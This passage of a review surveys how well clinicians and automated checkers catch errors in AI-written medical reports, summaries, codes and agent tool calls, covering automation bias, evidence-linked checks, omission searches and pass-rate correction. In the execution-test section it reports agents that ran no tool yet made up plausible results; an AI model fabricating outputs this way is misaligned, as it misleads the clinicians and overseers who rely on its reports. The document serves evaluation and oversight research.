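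Radiologists did much better at proofreading. In *Error Detection in Emergency Radiology Reports Using a Large Language Model*, Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave 12 radiologists 100 Chinese emergency reports, half of which contained a total of 64 seeded errors. The errors included dropping a "no", swapping left and right, and misspelling a word. Six radiologists worked under conditions meant to match those of a language model given no examples. The other six worked under conditions meant to match those of a model first shown six sample reports, five of which contained errors.

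| Two readers in each cell | Errors found, no examples | Errors found, with examples |
|---|---|---|
| Senior radiologists | 73% and 72% | 94% and 84% |
| Attending radiologists | 69% and 66% | 70% and 69% |
| Residents | 41% and 36% | 53% and 52% |

The radiologists raised false alarms on only 2–8% of the reports. *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow* describes a similar test by Gertz and colleagues, in which senior radiologists found 89.3% of the errors and less experienced radiologists found 80.0%.

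Detection rates are probably lower in ordinary review. The radiologists knew they were looking for errors, and half the reports contained one. Most of the seeded errors were also of kinds that can show in the text, such as a lesion described as on the left in one section and on the right in the next. If a report consistently places a tumour in the wrong lung, a proofreader can't detect the error without the scan.

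In *CARE*, Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026) had three clinicians compare AI summaries of consultations and hospital stays with the source records and highlight important content that the summaries had left out. The researchers had not planted any of these omissions. In 38 reviews without help, the clinicians found 50.4% of the omissions. In another 37, software marked source sentences that it classified as important and missing, and the clinicians themselves highlighted 60.3% of the omissions, though the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.08).

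Clinicians who were asked to look for omissions, and had the source open, missed about half of them. Some of those misses may be differences of opinion, because GPT-5 decided what counted as an omission, using a human-written summary as its guide. When two clinicians labelled omissions in a sample of visit notes, they agreed with each other at an F1 score of 0.72 and with GPT-5 at an average of 0.66.

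The most encouraging result comes from a small pilot, *The Impact of AI Assistance on Radiology Reporting* (Acosta, Dogra and colleagues, 2024). Three readers reported on 20 chest CT scans, starting from either a template of normal findings or a simulated AI draft. Half of the drafts contained one to three deliberately inserted errors. With a draft, the median reporting time was 435 seconds, compared with 573 with the template, and the final reports averaged 0.27 clinically significant errors, compared with 0.38.

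Signing every draft unread would have left at least about 0.5 seeded errors per report, so the readers evidently corrected many of them, unless the radiologist who graded the reports considered some too minor to count. But the researchers had built the drafts from the original radiologists' reports, so drafts without seeded errors gave readers a good set of findings to start from. The average of 0.27 combines the help from these drafts with any harm from the drafts with seeded errors, and the study was too small to separate the two. Four of its seven authors have ties to a radiology AI company.

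### When the suggestion is wrong

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation and disregard evidence against it. Dratsch and colleagues measured it in 27 radiologists, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning. The radiologists rated mammograms on BI-RADS, a scale of how suspicious a scan looks, while seeing a suggested rating they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggested ratings were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

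*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports a similar experiment in which nine readers examined brain scans. On some scans, the AI had marked an aneurysm (a bulge in an artery) that wasn't there.

| Readers | Mammograms rated correctly, right suggestion | Same, wrong suggestion | Brain scans called normal, no AI | Same scans, false AI finding |
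|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 63.3% | 23.3% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 60.0% | 46.7% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 63.3% | 63.3% |

The mammogram figures compare wrong advice with right advice, so the gap includes both the harm from bad advice and the loss of good advice. The aneurysm study compares wrong advice with no advice, which isolates the harm better, but each of its percentages is based on only 30 readings. Experience helped in both studies, but even the very experienced mammogram readers got more than half of the wrongly labelled cases wrong.

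A trial in lung pathology found much less harm. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), readers changed a correct diagnosis to the AI's wrong one in 12 observations, or 0.2%. The denominator includes observations in which the AI was right, so the percentage depends on how often the AI erred and can't be compared with the mammogram figures. Readers gave the same wrong diagnosis as the AI 93 times, but in 81 of those cases they had also been wrong without it, so agreement with a wrong AI doesn't always mean that the AI caused the error.

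Hiding an AI's doubtful suggestions only partly prevents the errors they cause. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested treatment decisions by 259 clinicians. Wrong AI predictions made them less accurate than they were without AI. When the system withheld those predictions, accuracy only partly recovered, and clinicians more often failed to treat patients who needed treatment. They may have taken the lack of a prediction as reassurance, though the increase did not appear among those who had used AI in practice before. When software flags some sentences in a draft, a reviewer could likewise assume that the unflagged ones are correct.

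### Warnings, examples and the order of work

General warnings seem to do little. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a review, reports that clinicians followed wrong advice on chest X-rays even when told that the system was unreliable. *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions*, a mammography pilot, reports an attempt to shift radiologists' attitudes to the AI beforehand. The groups did not differ significantly, although a pilot could easily miss a moderate effect.

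Giving reviewers examples of specific errors may work better. In the test by Shen and colleagues, the group with examples found about 70% of the errors and the group without them found 59%. Most of the additional errors found were left-right confusions, of which the group with examples found 85% and the other group 61%. The two groups found almost the same share of omissions, 63% and 61%. The groups were made up of different people, so the group with examples may simply have had better proofreaders.

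Reviewers could also commit to an answer before seeing the draft, as in independent re-coding. The residents in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* rated mammograms before seeing the AI's output. When they changed a rating, they said they trusted the AI more than themselves about as often as they said it had shown them something they had overlooked. When they changed only their confidence, the main reason they gave was trust. Answering first evidently doesn't prevent deference, but it does record what the reviewer thought beforehand. Because no group saw the AI's output first, the study can't show whether the order made the residents more accurate.

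None of these experiments compared short drafts with long ones, or the same draft with and without its source. Results from Bedi and colleagues' software suggest why length might matter. To keep missed omissions below its limit, the software had to mark 29% of the sentences in consultation transcripts, but 62% in hospital records, which were more than twice as long. A reviewer who has to check most of a long record gets little help from the marking.

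### Why errors get through

The best-supported explanation is anchoring, in which a reader's judgement moves towards an answer they have already seen. The aneurysm study measured this directly, since the same readers judged the same scans differently once the AI had marked them. The effect may not be specific to AI advice. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) reports that wrong advice reduced accuracy whatever its label in an experiment by Gaube and colleagues, where people wrote all the advice but the researchers labelled some of it as coming from an AI.

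It is much less certain that fluent prose makes reviewers miss errors. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls it plausible that confident wording increases automation bias, but notes that the studies it found had not tested this directly. The results of Shen and colleagues give the idea little support, because radiologists found hardly more of the misspellings (about 65%), which should interrupt reading, than of the omissions (62%). However, the misspellings were easily confused Chinese characters, so a reader could miss them without the sentence seeming wrong.

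The evidence that people find omissions harder to spot than false statements is also weaker than one might expect. *For the record*, a review of AI documentation, suggests that omissions may be especially difficult because the reviewer has to recognise what is absent. Model judges clearly have this problem, but the physicians in the patient-message experiment caught both kinds of error at similar rates, and the radiologists found about 62% of omissions and 63% of wrongly inserted words. The rest of the report often contained clues to the radiology omissions, for example when a finding was missing from the conclusion. When a fact is missing from the whole draft, the reviewer needs the source or a good memory of the consultation to notice.

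Checking the source takes time. Reviews in Bedi and colleagues' study took more than 11 minutes each, with or without the software. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes research on 146,000 patient conversations, which concluded that doctors may spend longer editing AI replies than writing their own. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* reports that earlier studies found automation bias grows as verification becomes more complex. Busy clinicians plausibly skip the source for this reason, but these studies did not record how often reviewers opened it.

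Editing records are weak evidence of whether reviewers notice errors. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, doctors changed a median of 9.0% of the words in AI-written visit notes and left 14.9% of the notes untouched. The average for individual doctors ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%. These figures don't show whether the untouched notes were correct or whether important errors remained in the heavily edited ones. Surveys are also limited, because respondents can report only the errors they noticed. In *Ambient AI in primary care*, 44% of British GPs who used AI scribes said they found errors in 10–30% of the documentation.

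### What reviewers catch, and what they dispute

Human review can still remove most errors from some kinds of draft. *For the record* cites a study in which human review reduced clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. Speech-recognition errors may be easier to spot than a language model's because they often make no sense in context, but *For the record* does not compare the two.

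Reviewers also find errors that software misses. In the study by Bedi and colleagues, the software flagged 56.7% of the omissions and the clinicians found a further 22.3%. Together they identified 79.0%, more than either did alone. However, the edited summaries improved by a similar amount with and without the software, as measured by an automatic check, so the extra flags may not have led to better summaries.

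A clinician can also spot a false explanation that looks ordinary. *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries* describes an AI summary that gave "worsening control" as the reason a doctor had increased a patient's diabetes medication. A clinician checked the full record and found that the doctor had raised the dose because the patient tolerated the drug, and that nobody had yet repeated the blood test. The drug and the increase were real, so a program that only checked whether they appeared in the record would have missed the error.

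Clinicians often disagree about what counts as an error. In the test by Shen and colleagues, two attending radiologists had nearly the same detection rate, 69% and 66%, but they agreed with each other barely more than chance would predict (kappa 0.02). Fox and colleagues describe a study in which clinicians found errors in 6.2% of a set of AI-written notes, while an automated reviewer found them in 24.4% of the same notes. Either the clinicians missed most of the errors or the automated reviewer was too strict, and the researchers published both figures without choosing between them. In *One note in three*, the share of sampled notes with a verified failure ranged from 28% to 97%, depending on the standard used.

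Disagreement about severity complicates seeded-error experiments too. Corbière and colleagues intended every error they put into CT reports to be clinically significant. Four radiologists who did not know the plan marked errors in the reports and graded 71% of the invented findings as insignificant, often because the finding was benign. In an experiment that counts only corrections, a doctor who notices such a finding and decides to leave it in gets the same score as one who never noticed it.

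## Which verification designs catch content errors?

A checker can find a content error only with information that the output doesn't contain. That information can come from the source record, other data about the same case, the result of running the output, or a second person who reads the source. Checks against the source catch false statements well, and the best one agreed with clinicians on about 93% of sentences. But they can't find omissions, and the best method for finding those missed nearly two-thirds of the notes that had one.

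### Testing each statement against the chart

An evidence-linked check requires a passage from the source record for each statement and tests whether the passage supports it. In *VeriFact*, Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues (2025) built one for summaries of hospital stays. A language model splits the summary into statements and the patient's chart into facts, which a program stores in a searchable database. For each statement, the program retrieves the most relevant facts, up to 50. The model then compares the statement with those facts and labels it supported, not supported or not addressed.

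According to one AI-written summary, doctors had intubated a patient because of worsening septic shock. The nursing notes showed that the patient was intubated for a procedure and that the tube was removed soon afterwards, so VeriFact labelled the statement as not supported. A program that only searched the chart for each term would have passed the sentence, because the patient did have septic shock and had been intubated.

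Chung and colleagues tested VeriFact on 13,290 statements about 100 patients, taken from summaries by doctors and by a language model. Three clinicians labelled each statement, and the majority label became the reference standard. On sentences from the AI-written summaries, VeriFact matched the reference standard in up to 92.7% of cases, while individual clinicians agreed with one another in 84.7%. Chung and colleagues suggest that VeriFact checks statements better than the average clinician, but the comparison favours VeriFact. A majority vote reduces the effect of individual errors, so it is easier to agree with than a single clinician.

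The overall figure is also a poor guide to agreement on errors. When at least one clinician judged a statement unsupported, agreement among the three fell to 31–34%. Some drop is inevitable, because this selection leaves out every statement that all three accepted. But 31–34% is about what a two-to-one split on every statement would produce. The reference standard is therefore weakest on the statements that a checker is supposed to find.

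An evidence-linked check can go wrong at each step. Splitting a sentence can create nonsense, as when the model turned a list of tests and findings into the claim that a heart ultrasound had shown no infection around the eye. Retrieval can miss the relevant passage. VeriFact's agreement with clinicians rose as it retrieved more facts and was still rising at 50 facts. The check also treats the chart as true, so an old misdiagnosis can support a new false statement. If a doctor adds something true that the patient has just mentioned, the check will flag it because the chart doesn't contain it yet.

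### Real quotations that leave part of a claim unsupported

Developers can also have a model attach a word-for-word quotation to each claim as evidence. A program can confirm almost instantly that the quotation occurs in the source, but finding it there doesn't establish that it supports the claim.

In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had 14 models answer 222 invented clinical questions from four American treatment guidelines. They counted how many claims came with a real quotation and how many of those quotations supported every detail. They also had a language model search the guideline sections for text that would support what the quotations did not.

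| Model | Claims with a real quotation | Claims fully supported by their quotations | Fully supported after the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 99.1% | 78.3% | 92.8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100.0% | 73.5% | 92.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0% | 37.1% | 85.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 97.9% | 33.1% | 88.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.5% | 24.9% | 38.6% |

In one answer, Claude Opus 5 advised counselling a pregnant patient about taking 81 mg of aspirin a day from 12 weeks' gestation. Its quotation covered the dose and the purpose but not the starting time. Most of the failures came from adding details that weren't in the quotation. Less often, a model made a recommendation stronger than the guideline did, or applied it to a wider group of patients.

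Most of these claims were probably not false, since the search usually found the missing support in text the model had already read. A low score means a reader can't verify the claim from the quotation alone. The scores depend on a language model's judgements of support, though these agreed well with those of two of the researchers on 70 cases (kappa 0.81 and 0.86). Long claims scored lower than short ones, but length doesn't explain the whole gap between Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.4, because Claude Opus 5 also scored lower on claims of similar length.

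A quotation can also fail to support a code because of what the code means. Suppose a coding system justifies I63.9 by quoting "stroke in 2019, no deficit". The quotation is in the note and mentions a stroke, but I63.9 is for a current stroke. To catch this error, the checker has to compare the quotation with the code's official meaning.

References to published papers raise the same problem. *The Provenance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026) reports that a program can look up a paper's number in PubMed, a medical research database, in under ten seconds. When a model cites a paper only by author and year, a person needs about two to five minutes to find it and verify that it supports the claim. In the same study, GPT-4.1 compared 200 claims with the abstracts cited for them and flagged 1.0% as contradicted. Looking for contradictions is a lenient test. Zhang and colleagues found at most one contradicted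 claim per model, so this test would have passed nearly all the claims that they marked as only partly supported.

### Choosing again among neighbouring codes

Yuan and colleagues designed a check for diagnosis codes called generate, expand and verify. A model first reads an outpatient note and proposes codes. A program then looks up each code's relatives, which are the codes that share its parent or grandparent in the code hierarchy and those the official index links to it. Finally, the model rereads the note and picks the description that fits best from these candidates, typically a few dozen.

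This worked as intended in the knee case. The program looked up the neighbours of M25.561 (pain in the right knee), and the model switched to M25.562 (pain in the left knee).

The table shows the effect on 120 test notes, scored by F1 for exact codes. The last column shows what a perfect choice among the candidates would have achieved.

| Model | First answer | After verification | Perfect choice |
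|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 3 | 41.6 | 47.2 | 54.1 |
| Claude Haiku 3, trained on 67 coded notes | 56.9 | 57.6 | 67.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55.6 | 55.5 | 66.4 |
| PLM-ICD | 24.8 | 29.4 | 31.9 |

Yuan and colleagues report a gain of up to 16 points for Claude Haiku 3, but 15.3 of those points came from training. Verification added 5.6 points to the untrained model, 0.7 to the trained one and nothing to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, since a model that can choose well on a second attempt has usually done so on the first.

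Even a perfect choice among the candidates would leave many errors, because they are all close to the first answer in the code tree. If the model overlooks a diagnosis, the program has nothing to expand, and if it starts in the wrong branch, the right code isn't among the candidates. In one case the model coded an abnormal lead level when the right code was for an unspecified abnormality in blood chemistry, and its second choice was closer in meaning but still wrong. The last step also selects the best candidate without checking whether any of them belongs, so it offers little protection against an unsupported diagnosis, such as the diabetes code based on an ordinary haemoglobin result.

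A model can also choose the wrong code from the candidates. In a separate test where the candidates always included the right code, a later version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet picked it 82.2% of the time when it saw only descriptions and 78.9% when it saw only codes.

### Searching the source for what is missing

To find omissions, a checker has to start from the source and check whether its facts appear in the output. A check that starts from the output misses them because it only examines what the output includes. *OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026) cites an evaluation of 147 AI-written chart summaries in which clinicians found 46 omissions but only five unsupported statements.

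Most of a chart doesn't belong in a summary, so the checker must also estimate which parts do. Lin and colleagues trained a small model to predict which sentences in a chart a doctor would use, based on hospital stays that doctors had already summarised. For a new summary, the software selects the 100 highest-ranked sentences from the chart, and a language model checks whether the summary covers each one. The sentences it doesn't cover become candidate omissions. This takes less than 20 seconds and costs between 3 and 13 cents per summary.

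Two clinicians reviewed the ten sentences ranked as the most likely omissions from each of 25 AI-written summaries. At least one clinician confirmed 56.4% of these sentences as clinically meaningful omissions, and both confirmed 28.4%. When a language model ranked the sentences instead, the figures were 33.2% and 6.8%, and the ranking cost about six times as much.

These percentages measure how often a flag was right, not how many of the omissions the software found. The clinicians also saw no decoys, so they may have been too ready to confirm. The training data are another weakness, because if doctors habitually leave something important out of their summaries, the software learns to treat it as unimportant.

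Fox and colleagues, who work for a company that sells evaluation software, could measure how well omissions were detected because they knew which fact each flawed note lacked. In their most precise design, a model lists the facts in the consultation transcript without seeing the note. Another model discards weak entries and grades the importance of the rest. A judge model then checks the note for each fact, and the software flags the note if a critical one is missing. It flagged 24.6% of the notes with an omission and 2.7% of the correct notes.

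Each flag names the missing fact, so a doctor can check whether the note records an allergy without rereading everything. The more sensitive version has a detection rate of 36.9% and does all the steps in a single prompt. It costs about five cents per note, a tenth as much when each consultation has one note, but returns only a score.

The way software combines its findings greatly affects how many omissions it catches. On a subset of the notes, flagging any missing critical fact caught 20.6% of the omissions. Averaging the same findings into a coverage score caught only 7.6% at the same false alarm rate, because one missing fact among about 38 barely changes the average. When the researchers also flagged missing facts of moderate importance, detection on the full set rose to 59.0%, but false alarms rose to 35.7% because good notes also leave out many such facts.

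Neither version reliably detects an omission when a trace of the fact remains in the note. If a finding is missing from the examination section but mentioned in the conclusion, the checker treats it as present. The single prompt flagged four of the 57 notes in which the fact still appeared in full elsewhere.

### Comparing the output with other data

A cross-source rule can catch wrong codes without the chart because a real illness usually has consequences that appear in other data. In the stroke audit, the rule flagged any doctor's stroke code without a hospital stroke code in the same year. The auditors found no support in the records for any of the sampled codes they could review. The code I63.9 passes a validity check whether the stroke is new or old, but a new stroke nearly always sends the patient to hospital, while wrongly coding an old stroke as new creates no hospital record.

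To build such a rule, clinicians first name a record that should exist if the diagnosis is true, such as an admission, a prescription or an operation. An analyst decides how close in time that record and the diagnosis must be, then searches the database for patients whose diagnosis has no match. A reviewer reads those patients' charts.

The rule's accuracy depends on how reliably the diagnosis leaves that trace. Suppose a database holds 1,000 acute stroke codes, of which 600 are right and 400 wrong. If 98% of the right codes and 10% of the wrong ones have a matching hospital record, the rule flags the codes without a match, which are 12 right codes and 360 wrong ones, so 97% of its flags are correct. If only 70% of the right codes had a match, the rule would flag 180 of them instead of 12, and a third of its flags would be false alarms.

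The time limit matters too. One patient in the audit had a 2019 hospital record of a stroke and an incorrect 2020 code for acute stroke. A rule that accepted a hospital record from any year would have passed that code.

The search can cover millions of records with little effort, so most of the work is reading charts afterwards. But the audit does not measure the rule's detection rate, because the auditors didn't review stroke codes that had a hospital match, and some of those may also have been wrong.

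Many errors leave no trace in other data. A patient with pain in the left knee has the same clinic visit and takes the same painkillers as one with pain in the right knee. Many errors about severity or about conditions that doctors only monitor also leave no trace. Two sources can also agree on an error because one was copied from the other, as when a hospital copies a clinic's mistaken diagnosis from a shared problem list.

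Rules can find some omissions by working backward from treatment to diagnosis. If a patient fills insulin prescriptions but has no diabetes code, the code is probably missing. This method misses conditions that were neither treated nor coded.

### Running the output and checking the result

Some outputs are code, so a checker can run them. The benchmark by Shapiro and colleagues includes questions that a model must turn into SQL, the standard language for querying databases. A program can run the model's query and a correct one on the same data and compare the results.

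Suppose someone asks how many patients had a stroke in 2019, and the model writes a query that counts visits instead of patients. The query is valid and returns a plausible number. Running it and the correct query on a test database exposes the error if the results differ, for example 15 instead of 12. But if every patient in the database has exactly one visit, both queries return the same number and the test misses the error. The test data must therefore include cases where likely mistakes change the result.

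Gurram (2026), in *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, applied this idea to AI agents that answer requests by calling software tools, such as a calendar, a weather service or a patient database. The tools were simulations, so he could recompute what a correct call would have returned. His validator works out from the request which tools the agent should call and with which arguments (the values it passes to the tool, such as a city or a date). It then checks four things:

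- the agent ran those tools
- the arguments were right
- the calendar or order book ended up in the right state
- the values in the answer match what the right calls return

The table compares this validator with two other ways of scoring the same runs. One is a text rule that accepts an answer if it shares certain words with a stored reference text. The other uses three language models as judges, which vote on whether the answer agrees with that text.

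| Model | Validator | Text rule | Model judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini (35 runs) | 77.1% | 54.3% | 48.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 69.3% | 71.2% | 34.0% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 66.3% | 74.2% | 43.1% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 56.5% | 60.8% | 20.6% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 47.1% | 68.3% | 30.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 32.7% | 52.6% | 28.1% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 5.6% | 63.4% | 29.4% |

The text rule's ranking barely correlates with the validator's (Kendall's τ = 0.14), and the judges' ranking matches the validator's only partly (τ = 0.52). Gemini 2.0 Flash, for example, called no tool in 94% of its runs and often made up a result. The text rule still passed its answers because they mentioned the right city or meeting.

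The reference texts described the task ("Weather analysis for Mumbai") without giving the answer, so no judge could tell from them whether the temperature was right. The result therefore shows the value of the missing information more than any weakness in the judges' reasoning. The models are also several generations old, and much of the fabrication happened because the test software let an agent give its final answer before its tool call had run.

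Gurram also changed one argument in the first tool call to a wrong but valid value, for example Manchester instead of London. The measured share of wrong answers rose from 52.4% to 74.5% according to the validator, rose by only 2.5 points according to the judges, and fell slightly according to the text rule. A lightweight monitor that stopped runs after repeated tool errors didn't help either, because a call with the wrong city runs without error.

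Gurram suggests comparing the arguments directly with the request. This rule would also catch the three-hour calendar entry from Ray's experiment, since the user asked for 30 minutes. It needs no simulation or model, but it works only for values the user stated.

Giving a judge the tool results doesn't guarantee that it will agree with a fixed rule. *AgentLTL* (2026) compared a model judge that could see the tool results with a rule that checks whether an answer is grounded in them. They agreed on 77.6% of 1,917 runs, but both rejected most answers, so chance alone would have produced about 75% agreement. The rule accepted 20.9% of the answers and the judge 6.4%, which *AgentLTL* interprets as the judge applying a stricter version of the rule. But the figures imply that more than half of the answers the judge accepted had failed the rule, so the two were evidently testing different things.

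An execution test is reliable only if its expected results are correct. In Gurram's benchmark, the calls stored as correct contradicted the request in 360 of 945 tasks, so he had to derive the right calls from the requests. Many outputs, such as diagnosis codes, can't be run at all.

### Having someone else start from the source

In independent re-coding, a second person or model codes the source record without seeing the first answer, which avoids anchoring. A program compares the two answers, and a third person settles any differences. This design can reveal every kind of content error, including omissions, because the second coder produces a complete answer instead of inspecting the first one.

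The main drawback is the time it takes. Clinicians spent 1,618 hours labelling statements for Chung and colleagues, about two and a half minutes per label. They only had to judge statements that somebody else had written, whereas coding a hospital stay from scratch means reading the whole chart.

Re-coding also misses errors that both coders make. Suppose two coders each get 100 of 1,000 records wrong. If their errors are unrelated, both will be wrong on about ten records, so comparing their work exposes at least 90 of the first coder's errors. If both coders make the same mistake on 50 records, it exposes at most 50. Two language models may share even more errors, as the six judges in Ghafouri's experiment did.

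People share errors too, especially when they work from the same flawed material. Three annotators in Gurram's study independently judged 100 agent runs and were unanimous on 91. His validator's verdict differed from their majority verdict on 18 of the 85 runs it could score. He checked those 18 against the correct tool results and found the validator right in 16 and the annotators right in none. The other two were ambiguous. In eight of the 18, the agent had run no tool but described a plausible result. In four others, the agent had rightly refused an action, such as booking a slot that was already taken. The annotators marked these refusals wrong because their task descriptions assumed that the action had taken place.

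Lin and colleagues found something similar when they tested the labels behind their software. Two clinicians and GPT-5-mini separately judged how far a doctor's summary reflected each of 300 chart sentences. In 58 cases the clinicians agreed with each other but not with the model. A third reader, who didn't know who had chosen which label, sided with the model in 26 of them. Many of these sentences were probably borderline, so the clinicians weren't necessarily wrong. But the result is a good reason to send the third reader some cases where the clinicians agree, as well as those where they disagree.

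### What each design can catch, and in what order to use them

The table combines the measured results with inferences from the information each design uses. "Yes" means a design can catch errors of that kind, though not necessarily all of them. A wrong source could be another patient's chart or an outdated guideline.

| Design | Wrong value | Wrong time or side | Unsupported statement | Omission | Wrong source |
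|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Form and terminology checks | Only impossible values | No | No | Only empty required fields | No |
| Cross-source rule | If the right value would leave a different trace | Time often, side rarely | If a true one would leave a trace | If a treatment or test points to it | Sometimes |
| Execution test | Yes | If the request specifies it | For results that a tool should return | For required actions and values | If it checks which record the agent opened |
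| Expand and verify | Neighbouring codes only | Often for side | Rarely | No | No |
| Evidence-linked check | Yes | If it tests every detail | Yes | No | If it checks where the passage came from |
| Search of the source for missing facts | Sometimes | Sometimes | No | Yes, but it misses most | No |
| Independent re-coding | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | If the second coder finds the source separately |

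It makes sense to run form and terminology checks first, because the other programs need output they can read. Rules that compare the output with the request or existing records come next, since they cost almost nothing per case. If the output can be run, testing it on a copy of the data adds little expense. Evidence-linked checks and searches for omissions need a language model, but the cheaper designs cost only cents per document, so these checks can still cover every output.

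False alarms can change this order because someone has to reread each flagged note. In a batch of 10,000 correct notes, the omission check, with its 2.7% false alarm rate, would flag 270. The version that also looks for moderately important facts would flag 3,570, and at a few minutes each, the doctors' time would cost far more than the software.

Independent re-coding comes last because it uses the most expert time. It suits cases where an error would be dangerous or expensive and cases the automatic checks have flagged. A hospital should also re-code a random sample of the outputs that passed every check, since nobody is otherwise likely to look for errors in them.

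## How can one tell whether a checker catches content errors?

To measure how many errors a checker misses, someone has to re-check a random sample of what it passed, or plant known errors and count how many it flags. The pass rate alone does not measure missed errors. In a study of hospital diagnosis codes, a checking system passed 84.6% of the codes. After correcting for the system's own mistakes, the estimated share of correct codes was about 86.6%, and about a quarter of the system's flags were probably false alarms.

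### From a pass rate to a correct share

A checker could pass 95% of a hospital's records with almost any share of them correct, depending on how often it passes correct records and how often it passes incorrect ones.

| Correct records passed | Wrong records passed | Share of all records that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 95% |
| 96% | 15% | 99% |
| 100% | 90% | 50% |
| 95% | 95% | Impossible to tell |

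The last row describes a checker that flags records at random. On well-formed records, a form check does no better.

The third column follows from the other two. Let c be the share of items that are correct, a the share of correct items that the checker passes, and b the share of wrong items that it passes. So a is 1 minus the false alarm rate, and b is 1 minus the detection rate. Everything the checker passes is either correct or wrong, which gives

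share passed = c × a + (1 − c) × b

and therefore

c = (share passed − b) / (a − b)

Lee, Zeng and colleagues recommend this correction for scores from model judges in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025). The correction comes from a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen on estimating how common a condition is using an imperfect test. If a equals b, the formula divides by zero, so no calculation can recover the correct share.

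An imperfect checker also makes systems look more alike than they are. In an example from Lee and colleagues, a judge rejects 10% of correct answers and accepts 30% of wrong ones. With this judge, a system that is right 60% of the time would score 66%, and one that is right 90% of the time would score 84%, so the 30-point gap between them would shrink to 18. The weaker system's score is too high because the judge accepts more of its wrong answers than it rejects of its correct ones, while the stronger system's score is too low.

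### Correcting a pass rate for 865,079 codes

Wang et al. built a system with GPT-4o to judge whether diagnosis codes were valid and applied it to 865,079 codes from the hospital stays in MIMIC-IV. (This is a different team from the Wang et al. who trained language models to code.) They report that 84.6% of the codes were valid. In validation, the system had a sensitivity of 95.4% and a specificity of 85.2%.

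Sensitivity is the share of positive items that a test recognises, and specificity is the share of negative items. If "positive" means a valid code, then a is 0.954 and b is 1 − 0.852, or 0.148. If 84.6% is also the raw share that the system passed, then

c = (0.846 − 0.148) / (0.954 − 0.148) = 0.866

About 86.6% of the codes would be correct. The system would have flagged about 133,200 codes, of which about 34,500 (26%) would be correct. It would have passed about 731,900, of which about 17,200 (2.3%) would be wrong.

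"Positive" probably means a valid code here. The system's overall accuracy in validation was 93.6%, which is possible only if about 82% of the validation codes were positive, and a sample with that many wrong codes would be very strange. The definition matters because if "positive" meant a wrong code, the same formula would put the correct share at 99.3%, and about 95% of the flags would be false alarms.

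The other assumption, that Wang et al. had not already corrected the 84.6%, is harder to settle. If they had, it would be the final estimate and the calculation above would correct it twice. Their 95% confidence interval, 84.5% to 84.6%, suggests they hadn't, because it is about as narrow as the number of codes alone would make it. An interval for a corrected figure should also include uncertainty about the system's error rates, which is usually much larger.

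For example, suppose experts had measured those rates on 500 codes, 410 of them valid. Lee and colleagues' formula would give an interval of about 84% to 89%. Running the system on millions more codes would hardly narrow it, because the uncertainty comes from the 500 codes the experts checked.

False alarms also make up a larger share of the flags where errors are rarer. Wang et al. found 93.9% of principal diagnoses and 83.8% of secondary ones valid. If the system's error rates were the same for both, the corrected figures would be 98.1% and 85.6%. About three-quarters of the flags on principal diagnoses would then be false alarms, compared with a quarter of those on secondary diagnoses. These figures exclude conditions the hospital failed to code, because the system judged only the codes it was given.

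### Why accuracy is a poor summary

A checker can miss many errors and still have high accuracy, which is the share of all its verdicts that are right. *Syndromic Analysis of Sepsis Cohorts Using Large Language Models* reports an example from a related task, in which a language model labeled the signs and symptoms in 303 admission notes, with about 400 possible labels per note. Compared with a physician's labels, the model's accuracy was 99.3%, but it found only 69.7% of the symptoms the physician had marked.

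The physician had marked only about 1% of the possible labels, so a program that never marked any symptom would have been about 99% accurate. A checker that passes everything is also highly accurate when errors are rare, so a checker's detection rate and false alarm rate have to be reported separately.

Both rates also depend on the reference standard. In the sepsis study, two physicians agreed with each other only slightly more than the model agreed with the first of them (kappa 0.73 against 0.69). When errors are rare, such disagreements can greatly distort the measured detection rate. Suppose 50 of 1,000 codes are wrong, and a reviewer recognises all 50 but also rejects 2% of the correct codes, or 19 more. A perfect checker would flag only the 50, so its measured detection rate would be 50 out of 69, or 72%.

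### Error rates that don't carry over

The correction works on a new set of items only if the checker's two rates are the same there. According to Lee and colleagues, it remains valid when the share of correct items changes, unlike some alternatives. It stops being valid if the errors become harder to spot.

A judge comparing two AI systems can easily pass a larger share of one system's errors than of the other's. Suppose both systems are right 90% of the time and the judge passes 96% of the correct answers from each. The judge passes 15% of system A's errors, which are clumsy, and 45% of system B's, which are plausible.

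| | System A | System B | Apparent lead of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| True correct share | 90.0% | 90.0% | 0 |
| Raw pass rate | 87.9% | 90.9% | 3.0 points |
| Corrected with the average rates | 87.7% | 92.3% | 4.5 points |
| Corrected with each system's own rates | 90.0% | 90.0% | 0 |

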